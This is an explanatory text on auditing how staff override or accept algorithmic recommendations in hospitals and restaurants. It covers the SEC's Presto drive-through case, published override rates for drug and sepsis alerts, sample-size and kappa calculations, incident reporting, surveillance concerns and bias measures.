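When several people handle a recommendation, the log may record only one person's response. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a hospital where nurses received the sepsis alerts and passed about 55% of them on to doctors. If the hospital measured overrides from the doctors' responses alone, it would miss the roughly 45% of alerts that nurses did not pass on.

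Presto Automation, a restaurant supplier, sold a drive-through voice ordering system and told investors that the system handled more than 95% of orders without intervention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, investigated and settled the case with an order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), which explains how Presto arrived at its figures. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

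Presto called its figure a "non-intervention" rate, or sometimes an "automated order completion" rate, and counted an intervention only when restaurant staff took over. In September 2022 Presto began installing a version built on its own technology, which used speech recognition to turn the customer's words into text. Agents in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, because this version could not process orders without them. The system then confirmed the order aloud to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but agents still entered about 70%.

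Some of the advertised rates came from another company's product. Until September 2022, every voice unit that Presto had installed commercially ran on a supplier's technology. Presto gave investors rates of 95% to 99% for these units without disclosing that the supplier had provided the data or that Presto had not verified it.

Several executives objected internally. One complained in January 2023 that Presto was claiming accuracy above 95% while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected the record only after it learned of the investigation. In December 2023 it disclosed that its own technology averaged a non-intervention rate of 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%. Its headline figure was too high for the average restaurant even by Presto's own definition.

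With the first version, for every 100 orders at an average restaurant, restaurant staff took over from the system on 15 and off-site agents entered all 100. The intervention rate is therefore 15% if only restaurant staff are counted and 100% if the agents are included. With the pilot version, agents entered about 70 of every 100 orders. If restaurant staff also took over on 15, between about 15 and 30 orders involved no human, depending on how many of those 15 the agents also handled.

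Presto defended the measure in a statement on its website, saying that restaurant operators care about running their restaurants well, not about whether their supplier uses people. This is reasonable for a manager planning a shift, since an agent abroad doesn't take a cook away from the grill. But a chain that wants to know how well the software understands customers needs the figure that also counts the agents' help. So does an investor, because the agents cost money and the supplier must hire more of them as it adds restaurants.

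Neither figure measures mistakes. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* reports that Presto later developed a version without the remote agents. Presto's interim chief executive said this version was significantly more efficient but declined to give numbers. He also thought agents had stepped in too often. If he was right, they entered some orders that the software would have got right alone. Orders that the software takes without human help can also be wrong, and the restaurant may not find out until the customer checks the food.

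The mystery-shopper figures for drive-throughs have a similar limit, because a shopper can hear an employee take over but would not notice an agent typing in another country. A chain buying such a system should ask what share of orders were completed without any human help, as well as what share its own crew took over.

### Published figures for drug alerts

Drug alerts have the most published research on overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The table gives the review's ranges for the main alert types.

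| Alert type | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Risk in older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

These ranges are so wide that a hospital can learn little by comparing its own override rate with the literature. The range in the last row is slightly too narrow, because the review also lists a study in which only 12% of kidney overrides were appropriate. The review gives no appropriateness figure for eight of the 23 studies.

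The emergency department in Seoul is at the high end for overrides, with a rate of 92.9% among the alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed. This is not an estimate for the whole department, because they took 200 logged overrides and 182 logged acceptances from alerts that doctors often overrode. Only 7.3% of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant to the patient, and 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate.

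After reading the patients' records, researchers counted 355 overrides, which meant that at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances (85%) were overrides. Many were re-orders of deleted prescriptions. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an earlier study at the same hospital, relied on the log and found an override rate of 61.9%. Re-orders don't account for the whole difference, because the hospital had changed its database of prescribing rules between the two studies. Still, a hospital that relies on its log could badly underestimate how often doctors override alerts.

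Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. Observers can see things that logs don't record, such as a doctor asking a colleague before clicking. But observation takes so long that samples stay small, and people may read alerts more carefully when someone is watching them.

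Kidney alerts in Boston-area clinics had a very different result from those in Seoul. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined three years of these alerts at 36 primary care practices. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%). The researchers reviewed 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate.

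The most common reason physicians and nurse practitioners gave for overriding a warning was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers agreed with about a third of those overrides. They approved 36% of overrides for renewed prescriptions and about 5% for new ones. A doctor renewing a drug has seen how the patient tolerates it, and so has more reason to set the warning aside than a doctor starting one.

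Reviewers approved 28.4% of the overrides by the 25 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, only slightly less than the 31.6% they approved for the ten others in the sample. Everyone in the sample had received more than 20 alerts, so these rates may not hold for the 544 prescribers who received fewer. Cho and colleagues left physician assistants out of one comparison because they could not tell whether the assistant or the supervising doctor had seen the alert.

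### Bad alerts and bad decisions

A workplace with a lower override rate can still have more bad overrides. In Seoul, 15 of the 382 sampled alerts, or about 4 in every 100, ended in a false override. The Boston practices had a lower override rate, but if the reviewed sample was typical, 55 of every 100 alerts there ended in an inappropriate override, about 14 times the Seoul figure.

Much of the difference probably comes from the alerts. The software in Seoul applied general rules without considering each patient's condition. The Boston practices had switched off their alerts for mild kidney impairment, so the remaining ones were more likely to matter. The reviewers also used different criteria. In Boston they looked in the record for evidence supporting the doctor's reason and sometimes could not find any, so some of the "inappropriate" overrides may have been sound decisions that were poorly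 documented.

The same contrast can occur inside one hospital. Poly and colleagues' review includes a study of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital in 2016 and 2017. Clinicians overrode about 97% of both dose alerts and kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 43.9% of the dose overrides. About half of the reviewed kidney overrides concerned potassium, magnesium and similar salts, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital could switch off many of those salt alerts, but it would need to examine more closely how clinicians responded to the dose alerts.

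Those clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, but reviewers found just three of the 21 overrides they checked appropriate. A hospital that investigated only its highest override rates would have missed the inappropriate overrides. This sample is small, as is the sample of 41 overrides behind the figure for dose alerts.

Staff sometimes override an alert because they have no real choice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. The prompt also fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record, and since that clinician was not admitting the patient, they could only dismiss it. The override rate for such an alert depends on how often it appears to clinicians it was not meant for.

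Override rates can also differ between departments because their patients differ. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes slow their breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 52% of these alerts in family and internal medicine and 14% in inpatient care. Across all departments, they overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% otherwise. If family doctors see more patients who have taken these drugs before, that alone could explain much of the gap between departments.

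### Rates for machine-learning alerts

Fewer studies report override rates for machine-learning alerts, and they measure different things. In one of the clearer records, Liu and colleagues found that acceptance of MedGuard's alerts, measured per flagged prescription, fell from 72% to 51% during 2023 and then levelled off.

The overall acceptance rate could have fallen even if no doctor's behavior had changed, so the drop may not be due to alert fatigue. The number of doctors using MedGuard rose from 17 to 44 during the year as more departments joined, and acceptance ranged from 0% in rheumatology to 97% in ophthalmology. The statistical model for the monthly trend adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for department.

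A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove the suggestions were right, because a doctor who wants the prescription to go through can accept a plausible diagnosis without much thought. At least one researcher worked for the company that makes MedGuard, and the study had no comparison group.

Even staff who made no errors would have a high override rate for sepsis alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested software from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records, in two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, but only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Staff who knew which alerts were correct by that standard would override about 92% of all alerts.

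The ideal override rate depends heavily on the time window. Of those 7,183 visits, 2,253 involved sepsis at some point, so the rate falls to 69% without the six-hour limit. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis but no alert, more than the number of patients with sepsis whom the software flagged. Override rates exclude them because staff had no alert to reject.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites research in which staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Many of the other 87% may have gone unread, so they can't all be counted as overrides. Acknowledging an alert, passing it to a doctor and accepting its advice are different actions, so the 13% for the Epic model, the 55% for the deep-learning alerts and the acceptance rates for MedGuard can't be ranked against each other.

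*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a narrative review, advises managers to supplement a single override rate by monitoring how many alerts each group of staff receives, whether staff can act on them, how quickly they respond and what happens to patients afterwards.

### Harm per override

Whether an override was appropriate does not determine whether the patient was harmed, so the researchers in the Boston intensive care units also checked patient outcomes. They reviewed 2,448 overrides and found 56 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine). There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference.

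These rates refer only to the 1,636 overrides, out of 2,448, after which the patient received the drug, because a drug can injure only a patient who receives it. A hospital that applied 16.5% to all its inappropriate overrides would overestimate the harm. In this study, about 450 of the 2,448 overrides were inappropriate, and 16.5% of 450 would be 74 events, more than the researchers found in total.

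The definition of harm was broad and included abnormal heart tracings, which indicate a higher risk of a dangerous rhythm but may occur without symptoms. These made up 36 of the 56 events. Only four events were definitely due to the drug. One patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. A clinician had overridden a warning about adding trazodone to ritonavir, and the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The reviewers considered the drugs only a possible cause because the patient's heart tracing had been abnormal on admission.

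An earlier study of intensive care found far less harm. According to AHRQ's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), researchers reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events. That is about one for every 6,700 overrides, compared with one for every 44 in the later study. A 150-fold increase in the actual risk to patients is very unlikely, so the two teams probably differed in which alerts they selected, how closely they searched the records and what they counted as an injury.

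In both studies, harm was more likely after an inappropriate override. This is consistent with the alerts being worth following but doesn't prove that they were. The sickest patients may need risky combinations of drugs and may also be more likely to have complications whatever their doctors prescribe. The later study adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, which partly addresses this problem, but it could not establish how the same patients would have fared if the clinicians had followed the alerts.

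### The outcome of the rejected option

No override study can observe what would have happened if the other action had been chosen. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a preprint with a company author, argues that overrides should be treated as valuable information about what experts prefer, and points out that their outcomes can be observed. Those outcomes don't show whether following the recommendation would have been better. If a doctor rejects a recommended drug and the patient recovers, the patient might have recovered faster with it.

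In a hypothetical case, a sepsis alert flags 100 patients. Nurses override it for 60, three of whom develop sepsis. The other 40 receive antibiotics at once, and none develops sepsis. The antibiotics may have prevented anywhere from zero to 40 cases.

| If the alerts for the 40 treated patients were | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| all right | 57 ÷ 57 = 100% | 3 ÷ 43 = 7% |
| all wrong | 57 ÷ 97 = 59% | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |

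The nurses' records are identical in both rows, so the nurses could have been nearly perfect, or they could have treated 40 patients unnecessarily and missed all three who needed treatment. Blood samples taken before the first dose would narrow the range, since they can show an infection that the antibiotics later cure. Expert reviewers can also judge the decisions by what the nurses knew at the time, but their opinions can't replace the missing outcomes.

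Restaurants can work out what would have happened without an override in some cases but not others. Suppose the software suggests 100 portions of soup. If the manager makes 120 and sells 110, the records show that the suggestion would have fallen ten short. If she makes 80 and sells out, the records don't show how many more she could have sold. A chain that scores only the overrides it can check will therefore learn more about increases than about cuts.

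Random assignment, as in the Chinese vending machine experiment, can show what would have happened under the other choice on average for a group, but not in an individual case. A restaurant chain could test its software's soup suggestions by following them on a few randomly chosen days. A hospital can't withhold antibiotics at random from patients who seem to have sepsis, but it could randomly assign two versions of an alert when doctors don't know which is better.

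A kitchen could send some of its discarded trays of chicken to a laboratory to learn how often the temperature rule leads staff to throw away uncontaminated food. It should not serve doubtful chicken to find out whether it was safe. A clean laboratory result would not mean the cook was wrong to discard the tray, because she had only a thermometer reading of 48°F when she decided.

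## Auditing overrides and acting on the findings

In an audit, a hospital or restaurant company samples past recommendations and asks qualified reviewers to judge how staff responded to them. The reviewers can judge the cook's decision to discard the chicken only if someone wrote down the 48°F reading. If they find a fault, the organisation changes the software, the rules or the training, then takes a new sample to see whether the change worked.

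### What the log must hold

The table shows a log entry for an invented sepsis alert.

| Field | Entry | What it tells a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Score 0.64, threshold 0.60: examine for sepsis | What the nurse accepted or rejected |
| Software version | 4.2 | Whether a later update has already fixed the fault |
| Inputs shown | Heart rate 112; high white cell count, two days old | What the nurse could see |
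| Response | Dismissed | Whether this was an override |
| Reason | "Leukaemia, count always high" | Why she disagreed |
| Time | Alert 02:14, response 02:21 | Whether she had time to examine the patient |
| Role | Night nurse | What authority and training she had |

The software must save the inputs as they appeared at 02:14. A reviewer who opens the chart a month later will also find newer blood tests, and may blame the nurse for missing a result that didn't exist yet. The version number matters because vendors change their products. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute and health system, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) advise hospitals to require vendors to flag any version change that may affect patient safety.

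The log should also link each response to later orders, since doctors in Seoul often deleted a prescription and then re-entered it. Even a complete log leaves out patients the software failed to flag, so the hospital has to look for them in discharge diagnoses and incident reports.

### How many overrides to review

Suppose a hospital expects about 30% of its overrides to be inappropriate and wants to estimate the true share within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is:

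*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected share, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence:

*n* = 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323

If the hospital cannot estimate the share, it should use 50%, which gives the largest sample, 385. A hospital with only 400 overrides in the period needs about 179, because each case it reviews is a larger part of the total.

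If two people each spend ten minutes on every case, 323 cases take about 108 hours in total. A margin of error of 10 percentage points would need only 81 cases and 27 hours, which may be enough to show that an alert has a serious problem.

A simple random sample can consist mostly of one kind of alert. In Riyadh, duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of alerts. If they made up the same share of overrides, a sample of 323 would contain about 258 of them and leave 65 for allergies, interactions and everything else. The hospital can instead sample each type separately, but it must weight the results by each type's share of overrides. Suppose duplicate-drug warnings account for 90% of overrides and allergy warnings for 10%, and reviewers read 100 of each, finding 10% of the duplicate-drug overrides and 50% of the allergy overrides inappropriate. The raw share of inappropriate overrides is 30%,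 but the weighted share is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%.

### Why accepted recommendations need review too

Suppose staff override ten of 1,000 recommendations, all correctly, but follow 90 wrong ones. They would get a perfect score in an audit of overrides alone, although they caught only 10% of the wrong recommendations. The 90 they missed are among the 990 they accepted.

Errors may be rare among accepted recommendations, so the hospital might start by checking whether there are any. If 2% are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The hospital wants this chance to be 5% or less:

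0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The hospital therefore needs to review 149 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If reviewers find none, the hospital can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 2%. If they find one, the rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%, and the hospital needs a larger sample to estimate it. In the example with 90 wrong recommendations among 990, a sample of 149 would contain 13 or 14 of the wrong ones on average.

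Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error they see and that the cases are independent. A hospital learns less from 50 overrides of one alert by one doctor than from 50 overrides by different people.

### Reviewing cases blind

In a blinded double review, two people judge each case without seeing each other's answers or the employee's name. The hospital can also mix accepted and overridden recommendations and hide the employee's response at first. The reviewers write down what they would have done, then see what the employee did and judge whether it was reasonable. This makes them less likely to side automatically with the software or with a colleague.

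The reviewers should know the work as well as the software. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviewed the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who wants both kinds of expertise when hospitals introduce a tool. Hagland explains that a nurse informaticist can trace an alert through the record system, while a triage nurse knows what happens when it arrives during a patient assessment. An audit panel needs both for the same reason. It also needs a pharmacist for drug alerts and a dietitian for malnutrition scores.

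Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 overrides. They both approve 60, both reject 20 and disagree about the other 20, with each reviewer approving ten of those. They agree on 80%, but some of this would happen by chance. Each approves 70 cases, so two people who approved 70% at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

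A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all cases get the same answer. If two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 cases and agree on 84 of the 100, kappa is only 0.11. A hospital should therefore publish the full counts with kappa.

Disagreement also limits what the audit can establish. In the first example, the inappropriate share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on how the hospital settles the 20 disputed cases. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range. If many disputes concern the same question, such as how old a blood test can be before a nurse should distrust it, the hospital needs a clearer standard.

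When the two reviewers disagree on a case, a safer method than discussion is to send it to a third person who hasn't seen their answers and keep all three judgements on file. In a discussion, the junior reviewer may give way to the senior one.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a dialysis patient looks wise if reviewers learn that she recovered, but may look reckless if they learn that she died of sepsis, even though he knew the same things at the bedside. Reviewers should therefore see the record only up to the time of the decision. Once they have committed to a judgement, they can read the rest of the chart and look for harm.

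### Incident reports at Duke Health

A random sample will probably miss a rare disaster, so hospitals also rely on staff to report incidents. But staff may not know that an AI tool was involved, and can blame its error on something else. Patients and families often notice harm early, but Joyce and colleagues point out that most clinical AI is invisible to them.

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to the form that staff already use for safety events. When a report has the flag, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, who are already accountable for it. The clinical reviewer records the severity, the root cause and the potential for harm, even if none occurred, and the owners carry out the remedy. Serious events go to senior AI leaders.

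Other complaints, such as those about usability or unfairness, go into a separate database. Dashboards show trends by tool, location and severity, with counts adjusted for volume so that busy hospitals don't look more dangerous than they are.

The flag still depends on someone suspecting the software. For every serious incident, a hospital could check whether any tool on its list of AI tools had produced a recommendation for that patient. Joyce and colleagues recommend keeping such a list and suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that look strange. They describe Duke's process in detail but give no results, such as how many events the flag identified. One of them works in Duke's AI governance programme.

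When a nurse overrides a wrong recommendation in time, the event is a near miss. Near misses usually outnumber injuries, so they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. But near misses shouldn't go into the random sample. If 97 of 323 sampled overrides were inappropriate and the hospital added 30 more that staff had reported because they were inappropriate, the share would rise from 30% to 36% even if nothing had changed on the wards.

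### A proposal to review every patient

In April 2026 a physician proposed a much larger review to the American Medical Association's (AMA's) Organized Medical Staff Section, which represents doctors on hospital medical staffs. In *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, Gold (2026) asked the AMA to recommend regular physician-led meetings, for example weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations, including delayed effects of earlier care.

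According to the American Medical Association's *Preliminary Report of the Organized Medical Staff Section Reference Committee* (2026), the committee heard strong support for the idea but objected to the fixed schedule because members worried about adding another meeting when many hospitals were already setting up AI committees. The committee recommended that physicians review all AI recommendations that affect patient care, and that each hospital decide how to do it.

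In June, the section sent the resolution to the House of Delegates, which sets AMA policy, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 OMSS Annual Meeting highlights* (2026). It's unclear whether the House adopted it. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes AI policies that delegates adopted at that meeting and doesn't mention this one, but the article isn't a complete list. Hospitals would be free to ignore the recommendation even if the House adopted it.

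Gold's proposal would cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides, and would detect harm that appeared weeks later. The difficulty is the number of recommendations to review. The two Riyadh hospitals produced about 4,800 drug alerts a day. If alerts like these counted as AI recommendations, a physician who spent one minute on each would need about 80 hours to review one day's alerts. A hospital could keep the best part of the idea by following the outcomes of a random sample of recommendations.

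Delegates also called for audits of the AI that insurers use to review claims, at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. A hospital could audit its own software on the same schedule.

### Who may change what

Auditors need to know in advance who can act on each kind of finding. The table gives one possible division for a hospital.

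| Finding | Likely change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is usually wrong | Narrow it or switch it off | Chief medical officer |
| The alert is right but staff override it | Change its timing, display or training | Clinical owner |
| The alert is right but its protocol endangers some patients | Add an exception | Committee of doctors, nurses and pharmacists |
| The software uses an old or wrong input | Repair the data connection | Technology owner |

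Joyce and colleagues recommend that the people who oversee a tool not be the ones who deploy it, if possible. A team that spent a year installing a sepsis alert has a reason to blame overrides on the nurses. The researchers also want hospitals to set safety thresholds before launch, along with plans for pausing the tool and working without it. If a hospital switches off a sepsis alert at midnight, for example, nurses need to know how often to check patients by hand.

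Some hospitals have put more work into checking AI tools before launch than into monitoring them afterwards. At Bryan Health, five groups of specialists each have a 12-question assessment for new tools, but the health system was still defining how to monitor them once in use.

In Philadelphia, the near-hard stop alert was withdrawn after an ethics board reviewed the trial and ended it because of treatment delays. A hospital that installs such a block for routine use has no trial board, so it must arrange its own review of delays. UC Davis also dropped the BioButton after its trial.

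After a change, the hospital should repeat the audit with the same method. Two samples of 323 can usually detect a fall in the share of inappropriate overrides from 30% to 20%, but can't reliably detect a fall to 25%, because the uncertainty in the difference is about 7 points either way.

The inappropriate share of overrides can also rise after a hospital improves an alert. Suppose staff make 1,000 overrides a month, of which 300 are inappropriate. The hospital then narrows the alert, which eliminates 500 of the appropriate overrides. The inappropriate share doubles from 30% to 60%, even though staff still make 300 inappropriate overrides and receive far fewer useless warnings. The hospital should therefore also report the number of inappropriate overrides per 1,000 patients.

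### Auditing a kitchen

A kitchen can adapt this cycle to the records it already keeps. When food passes a critical limit, staff write a corrective-action log. For an audit, the log must include the sensor reading, the probe reading, the time of each, the software's recommendation, what staff did with the food and who checked it. An auditor can compare the log with the waste record, since food that staff say they discarded should appear in both. Eight readings entered within two minutes at closing time suggest that somebody filled in the log from memory.

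The auditor should also test food that the software marked as safe. Two random probe checks a day would produce 149 checks in about 75 days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if errors occur 2% of the time. That rate is too high for allergy errors. For the same chance of seeing an error that affects one tray in 1,000, the kitchen would have to check about 3,000 trays. A quicker test is to create an imaginary patient with a sesame allergy, run every dish on the menu through the software and compare the results with the ingredients listed on the packets.

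For stock orders, the log should record the suggested and final quantities, the stock count, any correction to that count and the manager's reason for changing the order. The reviewer should judge the change before looking at the sales. If a manager ordered 330 portions of chicken because she was nearly certain a tournament would go ahead, her decision was reasonable even if rain cancelled the tournament. The audit should also include suggested orders that managers accepted unchanged, particularly for dishes that sold out.

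Most kitchens have nobody to spare for a double review. A chain could ask managers from two other branches to review each case, with the restaurant's name removed. A single restaurant that makes 30 edits a month doesn't need to sample them, because a manager can read them all in an hour or two.

### When an audit becomes surveillance

The log a hospital uses to find bad alerts also records what each nurse did and when. A nurse may stop making sensible overrides or reporting mistakes if managers can use that record against her. In the Black Book poll of 202 nurses, 38% felt safe overriding AI and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. TechTarget also reports that 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, and 71% said individual activities could be traced to a nurse.

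Over half (52%) had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. This can harm care and make the audit less accurate. If a nurse delays an entry so that it looks punctual, the log no longer shows when she acted.

The survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are. TechTarget gives no sampling method or response rate, and unhappy nurses may have been more likely to answer. Even with a random sample, the 38% could be from 31% to 45%. The article's wording, "overriding with AI", also makes it somewhat unclear what the nurses were asked. A single poll doesn't show whether the software caused the reluctance to report, or how many reports went missing.

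Other nurses have made similar complaints. *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nurses who answer advice and triage calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, see workplace surveillance as a growing threat to their duty of care.

Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026) surveyed 118 nurse managers about AI for documentation and found that they supported it if it was auditable and didn't shift legal or audit risk to bedside staff. Bedside nurses may have different worries.

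Near-miss reports can fall because staff stop reporting, even if safety hasn't improved. If a third of nurses stopped reporting, and they had reported as often as their colleagues, 90 reports a month would become 60. A dashboard would show this as an improvement in safety. The hospital should compare the reports with the errors that reviewers find in its random samples, which don't depend on staff reporting them.

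The most important safeguard is to separate learning reviews from discipline. Reviewers should receive cases without names, and someone outside the nurse's line of management should hold the key that links cases to people. Managers should see results by alert or by ward, never by person. If a reviewer finds signs of deliberate harm or gross carelessness, she should refer the case to a separate inquiry, which collects its own evidence and lets the nurse respond. The hospital has to define the grounds for referral narrowly and in advance, or staff will expect every case to be referred.

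This separation is hard to maintain when one system serves both purposes. Joyce and colleagues recommend tracking how staff use AI tools, retraining them as needed and removing access for serious misuse. These powers are sensible, but a nurse can't know whether the hospital will treat her overrides as expertise or misuse unless it tells her. They also ask policymakers to consider liability protections for hospitals that share safety information. Such protections could make hospitals more open with each other without protecting a nurse from discipline by her own manager.

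Removing names may not keep staff anonymous on a small ward. If only one nurse worked on Sunday night, a timestamp identifies her. The hospital can instead show reviewers how long after the alert she responded, such as seven minutes, without the date. It can also withhold results for any group of fewer than, say, ten people.

Staff should also know what the log records, who can read it and how long the hospital keeps it. According to El Financiero, AI Now researchers who interviewed unionised nurses concluded that hospitals often introduce AI tools without telling nurses. A hospital that tells nurses which alerts it has fixed because of their reports gives them a practical reason to keep reporting problems.

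## Monitoring bias in outputs and in overrides over time

An audit that gives one figure for a whole hospital can miss a fault that affects only some patients. Suppose a sepsis alert detects 80% of cases in every patient group, and one group accounts for a tenth of all cases. If detection in that group falls to 60%, the overall figure drops only to 78%. Joyce and colleagues want health systems to treat such bias as a risk to patient safety instead of a purely technical matter.

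### Where bias can enter

Bias here means that a system consistently treats groups of patients, customers or workers differently in ways their needs don't explain. It can come from the software's output, how staff respond to it, or the recorded outcomes the organisation uses to judge both.

Staff can make unfair decisions even when the software's output is fair. Suppose two groups each have 100 sepsis patients and the software flags 80 in each, so an audit of its output finds no difference. If nurses act on 90% of the flags in one group and 70% in the other, they treat 72 patients early in the first group and only 56 in the second. Staff can also close a gap. If the software flagged 80 patients in one group and 60 in the other, and nurses acted on every flag and found another 20 patients in the second group themselves, they would treat 80 in each. The hospital has to compare both outputs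 and final decisions across groups, because either comparison alone can be misleading.

Recorded outcomes are harder to check. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis software on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ dysfunction and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They acknowledge that this definition misses patients with sepsis whom staff never treated.

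Records omit cases that staff never test for, which can make software look best in the group that staff neglect. Suppose 100 patients in one group have sepsis and the software flags 60. Staff test and treat all 60, but only 20 of the 40 it missed. The records then show 80 cases, and the software appears to have detected 75% of them. In a second group with the same numbers, where staff test and treat all 40 unflagged patients, the records show the true figure of 60%. To find the missing cases, reviewers would have to read the charts of some patients whom nobody tested.

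### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen outcome comes from a 2019 audit by Obermeyer and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they used data from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital to study a commercial algorithm that selected patients for additional care. The algorithm used health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients.

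The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and an audit that compared its predictions with actual spending would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with measures of health. They estimated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital would make the same mistake with nutrition if it trained software to predict which patients will see a dietitian rather than which are malnourished. The software would then give low scores to patients whom doctors rarely refer.

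### Missed cases, false alarms and calibration

Once a hospital has a sound outcome, it can compare groups by three main measures:

- **Missed cases** are the share of patients with the condition whom the software does not flag.
- **False alarms** are the share of patients without the condition whom it flags.
- **Calibration** is how well the scores match reality. With good calibration, about 60% of patients who score 60% have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

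These measures can conflict when a condition is more common in one group. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 patients, and the software flags those who score 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 60% | 500 | 100 |
| Patients who score 10% | 500 | 900 |
| Patients with the condition | 350 | 150 |
| Missed cases | 50 of 350 (14%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| False alarms | 200 of 650 (31%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |

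The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the software misses 60% of cases in group B. To bring that down to 14%, the hospital would need to find 69 of the 90 missed patients. All 90 score 10%, as do 810 patients without the condition, so the hospital would have to flag about 690 of these 900. The false alarm rate in group B would rise from 5% to 78%. Moving the threshold can't tell these patients apart, but software with better information could distinguish some of them.

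*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found a similar pattern in models for emergency patients. Calibration was generally good in every racial group, but the model without race as an input identified 65% of the White patients who needed admission, 54% of the Black patients and 49% of the Hispanic patients. Its false alarm rates were 17%, 11% and 10%, respectively. Adding race as an input left overall accuracy at 77% but lowered the share of patients correctly identified as needing admission to 43% for Black patients and 39% for Hispanic patients.

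The hospital should choose its main measure of bias according to what happens after a flag. For sepsis, missed cases matter most because they can be fatal. If a flag leads to a risky procedure, false alarms matter more. The hospital should choose before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the software look fair.

Published audits often use a different measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Wong and colleagues compared AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found that accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but saw no major differences beyond that. Their comparison doesn't show how many cases the alert would miss in each group at the threshold a hospital uses.

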